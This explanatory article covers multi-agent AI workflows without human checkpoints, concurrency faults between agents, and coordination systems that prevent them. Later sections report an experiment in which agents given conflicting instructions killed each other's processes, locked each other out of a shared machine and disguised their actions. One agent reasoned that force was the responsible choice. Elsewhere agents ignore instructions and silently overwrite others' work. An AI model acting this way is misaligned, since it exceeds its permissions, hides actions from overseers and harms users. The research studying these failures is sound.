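# AI agent workflows without human checkpoints: how one agent can undo or get round another's actions

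## How agents plan, act and review without a person in between

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools that read or change things outside itself. It can pay a shop's customer a refund, for example, rather than just explain the refund policy as a chatbot would. Many companies now connect several agents into a workflow, in which one agent plans the work, others carry it out and another checks the result. A person approves the important steps in some of these workflows but not in others. In workflows without that approval, a company can pay out the wrong sum even when every agent follows its own instructions, because one agent overwrote another's work, reversed it, or changed a record that another agent's rule depended on.

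### Agents, tool calls and orchestrators

OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* divides an agent into a model that plans and decides, tools that fetch information or take action, and guardrails, which are limits people place on the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it act, and treats sending a message to another agent as an action. The simpler definition is practical for research because tool calls can be counted.

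The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model makes a tool call by writing a short structured request, such as the name "cancel_order" and an order number. A surrounding program reads this text, runs the matching function in the company's order system and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. If an older system has no interface for programs, an agent can use its screens as a person would, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*.

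A human checkpoint is a point between a request and its execution where a workflow stops until a person approves, rejects or corrects a step. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, uses order cancellation as its example. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. The model can still choose to cancel an order, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the call. Removing the checkpoint can be as simple as changing that setting, with no change to the agent's model, instructions or tools.

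Larger jobs usually go to an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and hands out the parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one. A lead agent reads the question, writes and saves a plan, and starts three to five subagents that search in parallel. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and a clear boundary to its task. Early versions gave vaguer instructions, and on a question about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The lead agent gathers the results, decides whether to search further, and passes everything to a final agent that adds citations. Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents* also describes a decentralised pattern, in which agents hand control directly to one another.

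Agents can also do the reviewing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents assigned to look for security flaws in open-source software and review each other's findings, with a separate arbiter agent making the final decision on each finding.

Two research agents that run the same search waste some money, but if two agents pay the same refund, the customer receives it twice and every later step starts from that changed state.

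### A shop that pays refunds through agents

In an invented online shop, an orchestrator receives customers' messages and assigns the work to four other agents. The refund agent follows a rule that allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, up to the price paid. The records agent corrects order data, such as a wrong address or a date that differs from the courier's. The goodwill agent issues small credits to unhappy customers, which count towards the same cap as refunds. The reviewer agent approves, rejects or corrects the other agents' work. It reads the reports they write about what they did.

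| Field in the order | Where the first value comes from | Agents that may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | Checkout system | None |
| Delivery date | Courier's data feed | Records agent |
| Delivery address | Customer | Records agent |
| Order status (open or closed) | Checkout system | Records agent, refund agent |
| Total returned to the customer | Checkout system, as zero | Refund agent, goodwill agent |
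| Review result | Reviewer agent | Reviewer agent |

The order is shared state, the general name for records, files or settings that more than one agent can read or change. The permissions prevent the refund agent from changing the delivery date and the records agent from paying anybody. But the refund rule depends on the delivery date, which the records agent can correct, so that agent still has some influence over refunds, whether or not anyone at the shop intended it.

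### One request, with and without checkpoints

A customer paid $120 for a coffee grinder. The order shows delivery on 3 March, and on 20 March she writes that the lid arrived cracked and she wants her money back.

In the supervised version, the orchestrator plans to confirm the date, refund $120 and add a $15 credit for the trouble. A support manager reads the plan before anything happens. She can notice if the orchestrator has misread the message, for example by planning a refund for a customer who only wants a new lid, or if the plan compensates one complaint twice. If she approves the plan, the records agent finds that the courier's record gives 5 March and proposes a correction. A clerk sees the old date, the new date and the courier's evidence, and can ask why the date is changing while a refund is pending. Next, the refund agent requests $120. A payments clerk checks the amount against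 the customer's account and any earlier payments, and approves it. When the request for $15 arrives, the same clerk sees that the full price has already been refunded, and refuses. At the end, the manager compares the reviewer agent's verdict with the order.

The payments clerk also does a job that nobody wrote into the process. She works through one queue, so she handles payments on an order one at a time, and she remembers the last one.

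If no people are involved, the agents carry out the orchestrator's plan immediately. The records agent changes the date to match the courier's. The refund agent finds that 15 days have passed since delivery and no money has been returned, so it pays $120. The goodwill agent checked the order just before that payment went through, so it also found no money returned, and it issues a $15 credit. Each agent files an accurate report. The date matches the courier's, the refund is inside the window and no higher than the price, and the credit was below the cap when the goodwill agent checked. The reviewer agent approves all three actions because each was permitted, even though the shop has now returned $135 on a $120 sale.

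On one order the loss is trivial. The shop uses agents because it has thousands of orders.

### Why firms remove the checkpoints

The obvious reasons to leave out human checkpoints are speed and labour. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents that are in use or on trial. Asked why they deployed them, 80% named higher productivity and 72% named fewer hours of human work, while only 12% named lower risk. A checkpoint adds back some of the human work that the agents were supposed to save. It can also delay the work, since a refund that takes the agents a minute may have to wait until Monday if the clerk has gone home for the weekend.

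Another reason for removing human checkpoints is that the people at them often do not check. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of those prompts, though they rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. The company then paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Fatigue seems to contribute, since testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted the automated check submitted about 25% more finished code changes.

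Anthropic sells this product and wanted to justify the change, and the testers were not working on their own projects, but the gap is still too wide to dismiss. The experiment tested whether a reviewer could spot one dangerous command. That leaves open the case of the coffee grinder, where each payment the shop made was harmless on its own and the clerk caught the problem by knowing about the other payment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

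### How common unattended workflows are

In July 2025, only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes alone, according to a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders (as reported in Fortune, 2025). The systems that Pan and colleagues studied between April and November of that year also had limited autonomy, with 68% taking at most ten steps before a person intervened.

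Surveys from autumn 2026 give very different figures. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment unchecked, and only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. In November, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a survey of 3,600 managers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. That question is broad, and the five kinds include older process automation and predictive analytics. The answers also reflect what managers believed their own teams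 were running.

One survey points the other way, towards keeping human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat readers whose companies deploy autonomous agents. In August, 32% already allowed some production changes without human review, but the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future had risen to 42%, from 20% in July. The samples were small and self-selected (140 people in August), so such a large rise in one month is somewhat suspect. Some respondents did have reason to be cautious, since 61% of those whose companies test agents before release had seen an AI feature or agent pass the tests and then fail in front of customers.

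Anthropic classified nearly a million tool calls made through its public programming interface and found signs of human involvement in 73% of them. The classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true share is probably lower, although some customers may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Nearly half of all calls came from software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to test for. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that many had moved from approving steps to watching the work.

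None of these sources measures how common the refund shop's arrangement is, with several agents changing the same records and no person between them. The closest figures come from Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), a survey of more than 500 technical leaders. It found that 57% used agents for multi-stage workflows and 16% for processes that cross several teams, but these figures include both supervised and unsupervised agents. Single unattended steps seem to have become common in large companies, while whole unattended chains seem rarer but are probably spreading.

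### Three ways one agent defeats another

In the simplest case, one agent accidentally overwrites another's work. The refund agent records $120 on the order as the total returned. The goodwill agent, which read the total when it was still zero, then replaces the $120 with $15. Neither agent has any indication that the other is working on the order.

In deliberate reversal, the second agent sees the first one's change and undoes it. Suppose the records agent is told to close every order once a refund goes out, and the refund agent is told to keep the order open until the bank confirms payment. Each agent thinks the status is wrong and keeps changing it back. Anthropic saw the same pattern when it told three agents to rewrite one program in three different languages and they began to undo each other's work.

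An agent can also satisfy a rule without erasing any work, by changing the data the rule depends on. For example, one agent might enter a later delivery date, which brings an expired refund back within the 30-day limit. The refund agent then applies its rule correctly to the new date, but it cannot tell whether the change was an honest correction or a way round the rule.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures into three types, according to the agents' objectives and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same objective fail to align their behaviour. In the paper's demonstration, one model trained on American driving rules and another trained on Indian ones had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. One yielded right and the other left, and they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared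 with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. *Conflict* occurs when agents whose objectives differ but partly overlap reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them at no cost to the rest. *Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as sellers fixing prices. The paper also lists seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or capabilities that appear only in the group) and security weaknesses.

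The two lists don't match item for item, though the first pair comes close. When agents serving the same shop overwrite each other's changes, it looks like miscoordination. But the cause may be order software that accepts a write based on an outdated value, and Hammond and colleagues treat failures of competence or vulnerability under the risk factors, outside the three modes.

When one agent reverses another's actions, the case does not always count as conflict in Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy. They expect agents with the same owner to be the most likely to share objectives, but one owner can easily give two agents clashing instructions. If the instructions are directly opposed, so that any gain for one agent is an equal loss for the other, the case falls outside the taxonomy, which excludes such contests when the aim is cooperation. Such a case counts as conflict only if the repeated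 reversals harm both agents.

The edited date fits Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy of multi-agent risks least well. If the records agent and the refund agent worked together to pay a customer who was owed nothing, that would be collusion, which the taxonomy extends to unwanted cooperation between agents with matching interests. If the refund agent merely read the new date, the two agents did not cooperate. A single agent with permission to edit dates and pay refunds could also do both alone, and the taxonomy would not cover that case. Conversely, price-fixing between sellers matches none of the three ways, since no seller overwrites, reverses or edits anything belonging to another.

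## Overwriting another agent's work by accident

Suppose a customer's $120 kettle arrives cracked. She fills in the returns form and, when nobody answers, complains in the shop's chat. The orchestrator treats the two messages as separate jobs and gives one to the refund agent and the other to the goodwill agent. The goodwill agent can credit up to the full price of a damaged item, but refunds and credits together must not exceed the price paid.

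| Seconds | Refund agent | Goodwill agent | Total shown on the order | Money paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads "refunded: 0" | | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | | Reads "refunded: 0" | $0 | $0 |
| 40 | Pays $120, writes "refunded: 120" | | $120 | $120 |
| 55 | | Pays $120, writes "refunded: 120" | $120 | $240 |

Each agent stayed within the $120 cap, because it had read that nothing had been refunded yet. But the shop has paid out $240 in total. The order shows $120 refunded, as it would after one correct refund, so a reviewer agent that reads only the order will find nothing wrong.

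### Stale reads, lost updates and write skew

An agent makes a stale read when it acts on a value that another agent has since changed. The goodwill agent did this at 55 seconds, when it relied on a zero that was 15 seconds out of date.

A lost update is a change that disappears because another agent unknowingly overwrites it. The goodwill agent replaced the refund agent's "120" with its own "120". The two numbers happen to be equal, so the field looks unchanged, but the record is missing one of the payments.

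Fixing the lost update alone would not prevent the overpayment. If the tool added each payment to the total instead of replacing the total, the order would correctly show $240, and somebody might notice the overpayment. But the goodwill agent would still have paid, because it relied on an out-of-date total of zero.

Write skew can happen even when no agent overwrites anything. Two agents read the same data and write to different places, and together they break an invariant, a condition that must always hold. Suppose the order has separate fields for refunds and credits, and their sum must not exceed the price. Each agent reads zero in both fields and writes 120 in its own. Either change would have been fine alone, but together they again leave the shop out $240.

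Programming agents run into the same faults. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two agents that open the same file, one to speed up a function and the other to fix a bug in a different function. Each saves the whole file, so the second save erases the first agent's work. In another example, one agent writes code that calls a function named f_A while a second agent renames that function func_A. Both complete their tasks, but the program now has a broken import.

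### Why slow reasoning makes collisions likelier

Ordinary software can make all of these mistakes, and database engineers have worked on them since the 1970s. Agents lengthen the gap between reading and writing. Yang and colleagues put an agent's reasoning time at seconds to minutes, compared with milliseconds for a simple tool call.

For a rough estimate, suppose other agents change an order about once an hour, at random moments. The chance that at least one change falls in the *t* hours between reading the order and writing to it is 1 − e^(−t). For a conventional program that reads and writes within 10 milliseconds, the chance is about 1 in 360,000. For an agent that thinks for two minutes, it is about 3%. In a real shop, the changes are not random, because one complaint can set several agents to work on the same order at the same moment, as happened to the customer with the kettle.

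Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that the result of each read stays in the agent's context, the running text it reasons from. The agent goes on treating an old value as true until it reads the record again or is told of the change. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes a test of this built from 40 question-answering tasks. The experimenters alter a document before the agent starts, wait until the agent has read the altered passage, and then restore the original. The agent's context is then wrong even though the document is correct, so checking the document at the end would not reveal the error.

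Agents also tend to read widely before they begin, searching whole code repositories and listing everything on a cluster of servers, so they have more outdated values to rely on by mistake. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) reports that current orchestrators do not track what agents read and write, even though agents increasingly work in parallel. It also reports that the resulting faults appear even in simple coding tasks.

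### Serializable runs and the precedence graph

Some interleaving is harmless, so engineers need a way to tell harmless runs from harmful ones. The usual standard is serializability, which means that the outcome is the same as if the agents had worked one after another in some order. Lyu and colleagues define this by two conditions. Every agent must have seen what it would have seen at its place in that order, and every record must end up as that order would have left it.

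Serializability is useful because it protects invariants without anyone having to list them. If each agent, working alone on a valid order, keeps the total within the price, then agents running one after another do too, because each leaves a valid order for the next. A serializable run has the same outcome as running the agents one at a time in some sequence, so it also keeps the total within the price.

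Comparing a run with every possible order soon becomes impractical (ten agents have more than 3.6 million orders), so database engineers draw a precedence graph instead. Each agent is a point. An arrow goes from one agent to another if both used the same record, at least one of them wrote to it, and the first agent used it earlier. If the arrows form no loop, the agents can be put in an order that agrees with every arrow, and the run is serializable. A run with a loop fails the test, but a few such runs still have an acceptable outcome, so a loop is a reason to check the outcome.

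For the kettle, the arrows are:

- Refund agent → goodwill agent, because the refund agent read the total at 0 seconds and the goodwill agent wrote it at 55.
- Goodwill agent → refund agent, because the goodwill agent read the total at 5 seconds and the refund agent wrote it at 40.
- Refund agent → goodwill agent again, because both wrote the total and the refund agent did so first.

The first two arrows already make a loop, so the run is not serializable. The payouts also show this. If the refund agent had gone first, the goodwill agent would have read "refunded: 120" and paid nothing, and the refund agent would also have paid nothing if it had gone second. The company would have paid $120 in either order, but in this run it paid $240.

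Different orders may lead to different outcomes, and serializability allows any of them. If the second $120 refund were a $15 credit instead, one order would end with a full refund and no credit, and the other with a $15 credit and a $105 refund.

### The canary anomaly

Lyu and colleagues measured a similar failure on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, a system that keeps programs running across many machines. Each service on the cluster runs from an image, a packaged version of its program. A faulty update had left three services (geo, profile and reservation) on a bad image. One agent had to find every affected service and restore the good image. A second agent had instructions to read geo's current image and create a canary release that matched it. A canary release is a copy of the service that later takes a small share of the traffic so that engineers can spot problems early.

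| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty update puts three services on the bad image |
| Before 4.5 | The repair agent lists the services and finds three to fix |
| 4.5 | The canary agent reads geo's image, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 | The canary agent creates the canary from the bad image |
| 8.2 | The repair agent puts the three services back on the good image |

Both agents reported success, but the canary was left on the bad image. The canary was not yet running any copies of the program, so no alarm would have gone off until the next release sent customers to it.

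Running the two agents one after the other, in either order, would not give this result. If the repair agent goes first, the canary agent copies a good image. If the canary agent goes first, the repair agent finds four bad services and fixes them all. The precedence graph has a loop again because the repair agent listed the services before the canary agent added one, and the canary agent read geo's image before the repair agent changed it.

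A common precaution is to give each agent separate things to write. Claude Code's agent teams, for example, receive instructions to work on different files. The agents in the canary case already wrote to separate things, since one changed only existing services and the other only created a new one. This didn't prevent the problem, which came from what they read. The case is a write skew, like the order with separate fields for refunds and credits.

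Another precaution is to give every agent its own copy of everything and merge the copies at the end. This works for files, within limits, but not for a running cluster or the shop's bank account, because nobody can make a private copy of those.

Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, since every step was correct when the agent took it. That is a little too generous to the repair agent, which saw the new canary listed in its closing check and decided that it was not part of the incident. A more careful agent might have checked which image the canary used. The kettle case supports their argument better, because nothing either agent read before paying hinted at a second payment.

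### Locking, retrying and notifying

Databases have two classical ways to make concurrent work serializable, and both suit agents badly.

With locking, an agent takes a shared lock on a record before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it, and keeps its locks until it has finished. Several agents can hold a shared lock at once, but an agent can get an exclusive lock only when no other agent holds a lock on the record. In the kettle case both agents take a shared lock on the order, and then each waits for the other to release it, which is a deadlock. The system has to undo one agent's work and make it start again. That agent then reads "refunded: 120" and pays nothing, so the result is correct but takes longer. In the canary case the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The canary agent lost all its work and spent about 21 seconds suspended. The whole run took 53.1 seconds,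 compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other.

Validate-and-retry lets agents work without locks. Before an agent's changes take effect, the system checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, it discards the work and the agent starts over. The goodwill agent would fail this check and find $120 already refunded on its second attempt. The shop would have to run the check before sending the payment, since rejecting an entry in the order does not recover money from the customer's bank. In the canary case, the agent had begun by reading the whole cluster, so each of the three repairs conflicted with something it had read. The agent lost about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

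Lyu and colleagues' own system, CoAgent, uses an agent's ability to judge whether a change matters to its plan, which a database transaction cannot do.

1. CoAgent gives every agent a place in line before any of them starts. The agents still work at the same time. The line only settles whose change counts as earlier.
2. An agent that reads a record receives the value appropriate to its place, without changes by agents behind it.
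3. Changes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that an agent behind it has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent a notice with the new value.
4. The later agent decides whether the change affects its plan, and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
5. If a change arrives out of order, CoAgent undoes the writes that should have come after it and reapplies them in the right order. Each tool prepares its own way of undoing a change in advance.

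The notices travel only backwards along the line, which keeps agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y* while another must set *y* to half of *x*. If each agent received notices of the other's changes, every correction would set off another. With a fixed line, the first agent sets its value once, the second adjusts to the new value, and both finish.

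In the canary case, the canary agent received a notice that geo had a new image. The agent checked, found that only the canary's image was affected, and fixed it with a single command. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after the change that triggered it. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 31.8 seconds without coordination.

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials of each pair. Half of the pairs were office work such as email and calendars, and half were repairs to live clusters. The table compares each method with running the agents one after the other. Token cost is the amount of text the models processed, which AI providers charge for.

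| Method | Speed | Token cost | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | 87% of trials ended in a wrong state |
| Locking | 1.04× | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Validate-and-retry | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Agents misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

Uncoordinated agents therefore passed only 13% of trials. That figure is not an estimate for everyday work, because the researchers designed the second task in each pair to collide with the first. The tasks in the original benchmarks never competed for the same records. The experiment shows that agents usually fail when they collide, and that the classical remedies use up nearly all the time saved by working in parallel.

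### What CoAgent assumes about its agents

CoAgent guarantees serializability only if each agent can do its job correctly when working alone and acts only through tools that declare what they read and write. The second condition rules out an unrestricted command line, so Lyu and colleagues added a separate agent that builds such tools on request. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks, and the working agents passed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an unrestricted command line.

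The boldest assumption is that an agent judges every notice correctly. In five of the hundred trials, an agent wrongly decided that a change it had been notified of didn't matter to its task. The agents used a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better.

The shop would depend heavily on that judgement. CoAgent treats payments, like sent emails, as actions it cannot undo, so it blocks an agent from paying until every agent ahead of it has finished. The goodwill agent would wait for the refund agent, then receive a notice that the order now shows $120. It would pay nothing if it read the notice correctly, but if it misread 5% of these notices, the shop would pay twice on about 50 of every 1,000 colliding requests, and CoAgent could not automatically undo those payments. It seems unwise to let a model make the last check on a rule as simple as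 a refund cap.

### Refusing changes based on old reads

Two other systems reject a stale change without asking the agent. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one for programming agents, called STORM. Every file has a version number that rises with each change. When an agent tries to save a file, STORM uses these numbers to check whether any file the agent has read has since changed. If so, it refuses the save and shows the agent what is new. It then briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's attempts.

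Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python libraries with their working code removed. The agents had to rewrite the code to pass the libraries' tests. The table shows the average share of tests passed per library, then the share of all tests passed, which gives large libraries more weight.

| Model | One agent | Four agents, separate copies | Four agents with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% / 20.7% | 63.8% / 24.6% | 82.5% / 46.2% |
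| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% / 34.0% | 57.4% / 16.7% | 70.5% / 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% / 26.8% | 44.0% / 18.5% | 63.2% / 32.3% |

STORM beat separate copies with every model, but it didn't always beat a single agent. With Qwen and DeepSeek, the single agent did better on the average library, and the team did better only on the large ones. The teams could also take more steps, since the single agent was limited to 100 and each of the four programmers could take 80 per task. STORM's agents also left comments in the code to explain their intentions, which may account for some of its lead over separate copies.

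Liu and colleagues also tried telling the agents to stay within their own files. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were 65.4% and 24.0%, close to those with separate copies. The agents frequently broke the instruction and silently overwrote one another's work. Dividing the work more finely did not prevent overlap either. With four programmers, 91% of tasks involved a single file, yet about 22% of first-round tasks shared files with another agent's task. With up to eight programmers, the overlap rose to 35%.

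*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) applies a similar check to shared records in general. The system logs every record an agent fetches and refuses the agent's change if any of those records has changed since. Khan reports that when four agents wrote to one shared record without such a check, they silently overwrote each other in 20 of 20 trials. He gives little detail about that test, and the section he cites for it describes a different study, but his larger experiments support the finding. In one, four agents made 40 contributions per trial. All 40 survived with the check on, but only 10 survived with it off, when the last agent to write always overwrote the others. In another, on planning data systems, 590 of 639 unchecked changes relied on out-of-date information.

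Preserving every agent's work takes time. The trials that kept all 40 contributions took a median of 131 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for those that lost three quarters of them. Agents also need more retries as more of them try to change the same record. Khan found that with 32 agents, each would need up to 28 retries for a 95% chance of saving its change.

A version check also can't confirm that an agent is reasoning from the latest order, only that the agent has fetched it. In one of Khan's tests, agents submitted changes with the current version number while still working from an old copy in their context, and the check accepted the changes.

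### How many coordination failures are timing failures?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that researchers attribute to poor coordination or communication between agents are really concurrency failures, which developers should handle with locks, version checks and similar mechanisms. They limit the claim to agents that share records and change them while others are reasoning. They say better models will not solve the problem, because a conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good each agent is.

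They are clearly right about cases like the kettle and the canary, but it is much harder to say how common such cases are. Yang and colleagues cite a figure of 36.9% for "inter-agent misalignment" from an audit by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, and attribute it to stale reads and inconsistent state. The audit sorted failures into 14 types in three groups. An early version covered just over 200 runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this version attributed 41.8% of failures to how people had specified the system, 36.9% to misalignment between agents and 21.3% to poor checking of results.

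The details of the audit don't support Yang and colleagues' reading of it. In a later version, based on 1,642 runs, the misalignment group accounts for about 32% of failures. Its largest type, at 13.2% of all failures, is an agent whose action does not match its own reasoning, a mistake an agent can make when working alone. The group also includes agents that failed to ask for clarification and agents that ignored what another agent had told them, and changing the order of reads and writes would fix few of those. Timing problems in this group can therefore explain at most about a fifth of all failures, and probably well under that.

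The audit by Cemri and colleagues is also dated. It found failure rates from 41% to 86.7% using models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7. Current models presumably make fewer reasoning mistakes but don't necessarily collide less often, so timing may account for a larger share of the remaining failures, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Yang and colleagues also cite better evidence from CAID, a system for programming agents. It scored 55.5% when the agents shared one workspace and 63.3% when each had its own copy and the system checked the merged result. A single agent scored 57.2%, so the agents did slightly worse than one working alone when they shared a workspace, and about six points better when they were kept apart. Even then, they missed more than a third of the marks for reasons that isolation did not address. Yang and colleagues complain that most benchmarks report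 only total success and so cannot separate failures of timing from failures of ability.

Some failures don't involve a shared record. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each hold private information. One type is "undiscovered capability", where the team doesn't discover a useful ability it has. Reordering reads and writes can't fix such failures because the agents have no common record.

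Other timing failures involve information outside the database. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that orders supplies after checking the stock, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. Any of these can change between the check and the purchase. The database can keep its own reads and writes in perfect order and still accept a purchase that relies on a certificate the issuer has just withdrawn. The refund shop has the same problem if it shortens its 30-day limit while an agent is working on a request. He and Yu propose recording everything the agent relied on, and either keeping it fixed until the agent's change is final or checking it again before then. Their prototype stopped every fault they deliberately introduced and added about 3 milliseconds to each change. This supports Yang and colleagues' way of thinking, but the remedy requires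 far more than an ordinary database lock.

The clearest counterexample is an experiment in which Khan had four agents write to a single record, such as an investment portfolio plan. When S-Bus rejected stale changes and made the agents try again, the final record contradicted itself in all 90 trials, compared with 77 of 90 (85.6%) without the check. An AI model judged the records, and Khan had not validated its verdicts on this question against people's, but the explanation is plausible. The check preserved more of the agents' contributions, and those contributions disagreed. For example, one agent set the share of equities at 65% and the next set it at 60%. Khan recommends that agents work on such a record in sequence, so that each can build on the previous agent's work. But if their instructions give them different targets, working in sequence only determines which agent's number ends up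 in the record.

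## Agents with conflicting instructions that reverse each other's work

In the days between a refund and the bank's confirmation, the shop's records agent must close the order and its refund agent must keep it open, so no order status can satisfy both instructions.

### How the loop starts and ends

1. The refund agent pays a customer $120. The records agent sees the payment and closes the order.
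2. The refund agent looks for the bank's confirmation, finds none, and notices that the order is closed. Nothing in its instructions explains this, so it treats the closure as a mistake and reopens the order.
3. On its next check, the records agent finds a refunded order still open and closes it again.
4. After a few rounds, one agent concludes that something is undoing its work on purpose. It starts to protect its change, for example by checking every minute instead of every hour.
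5. The other agent now finds its corrections disappearing faster, takes this for an attack, and protects its own change in the same way.

Even if both agents keep checking only once an hour, they can change the order's status 144 times in three days. If the shop emails customers whenever an order closes, this customer gets 72 emails. The loop stops if the bank confirms the payment, because both agents then want the order closed, but it continues if the bank rejects the payment.

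Two agents can repeatedly reverse each other's changes when their instructions require different values in the same record at the same time and both have permission to change it. Both must also keep checking the record. If one agent acts once and never checks again, the other reverses that change and the exchange ends.

The version checks that prevent accidental overwriting don't stop this loop. Each agent reads the latest status before changing it, so the database accepts every change. The loop is even serializable if each check counts as a separate job, since the agents take turns.

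A person can end the loop by rewriting one of the instructions. Otherwise it continues until one agent loses access to the record or gives up, the two agree, or time or money runs out.

### Three agents and one backend

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic deliberately gave three agents conflicting instructions for rewriting the same program. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. One agent had to convert it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. The agents started with no information about each other. The researchers carried out 120 runs per model and watched each run for four hours.

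All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, but each agent was following its own instructions. They stopped one another's processes and locked one another out of the shared machine, and some disguised what they were doing. One agent, a copy of Mythos Preview, noted that a lockout might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the live system unusable. Forcibly stopping the others can therefore seem like the responsible choice to an agent that sees no other way to end the conflict.

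Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. The table adds two figures for endings by force from the software vendor Hyrax.

| Ending | What counted | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out | 61% of runs with Sonnet 4.6, 60% with Opus 4.6 |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part any longer | At most 2% with Mythos 5 |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict | 98% with Mythos 5 |
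| Not settled | The fight was still going after four hours | Dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, at most 2% with Mythos 5 |

Anthropic concludes from the test that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can resort to force sooner. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, which are newer than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, mostly settled within two hours, but the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating. Some runs counted as truces even though one agent had won by force before it reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce.

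In these results, the newest models usually reached a peaceful ending, but the ending is a poor measure of the harm done along the way. If the refund agent is locked out for an hour, customers wait an extra hour for their money, even if an apology follows.

Agents running newer models also sometimes avoid conflict by working separately. In another of Anthropic's experiments, teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game in a shared code repository. In the 80-agent teams, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few were accepted into the shared program, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but they hardly touched one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Working separately makes sense when agents have separate files, but it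 doesn't help agents that must share one backend or one status field.

Conflicting instructions appear to matter more than the collisions themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to divide up a set of goals, and the team's result depended on how soon the last agent finished. The paper reports 8,511 conflicts, nearly all over goals. Five of the seven models agreed on how to resolve more than 90% of their conflicts in the first round. These were small models, far less capable than the Claude models that sabotaged each other, but their agents shared an objective. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

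The backend experiment cannot show how often such fights happen at work, because its designers chose tasks that could not all succeed, gave the agents administrator rights and used only Claude models. Anthropic says behaviour it saw in real use inspired the test, but it describes no particular case. A blog post, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), reasonably calls the set-up closer to a stress test. It adds that an orchestrator could have prevented the fight by choosing one language before the work began.

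### Truces that dropped the users' instructions

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed the code they had used against each other, explained why their tasks conflicted and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

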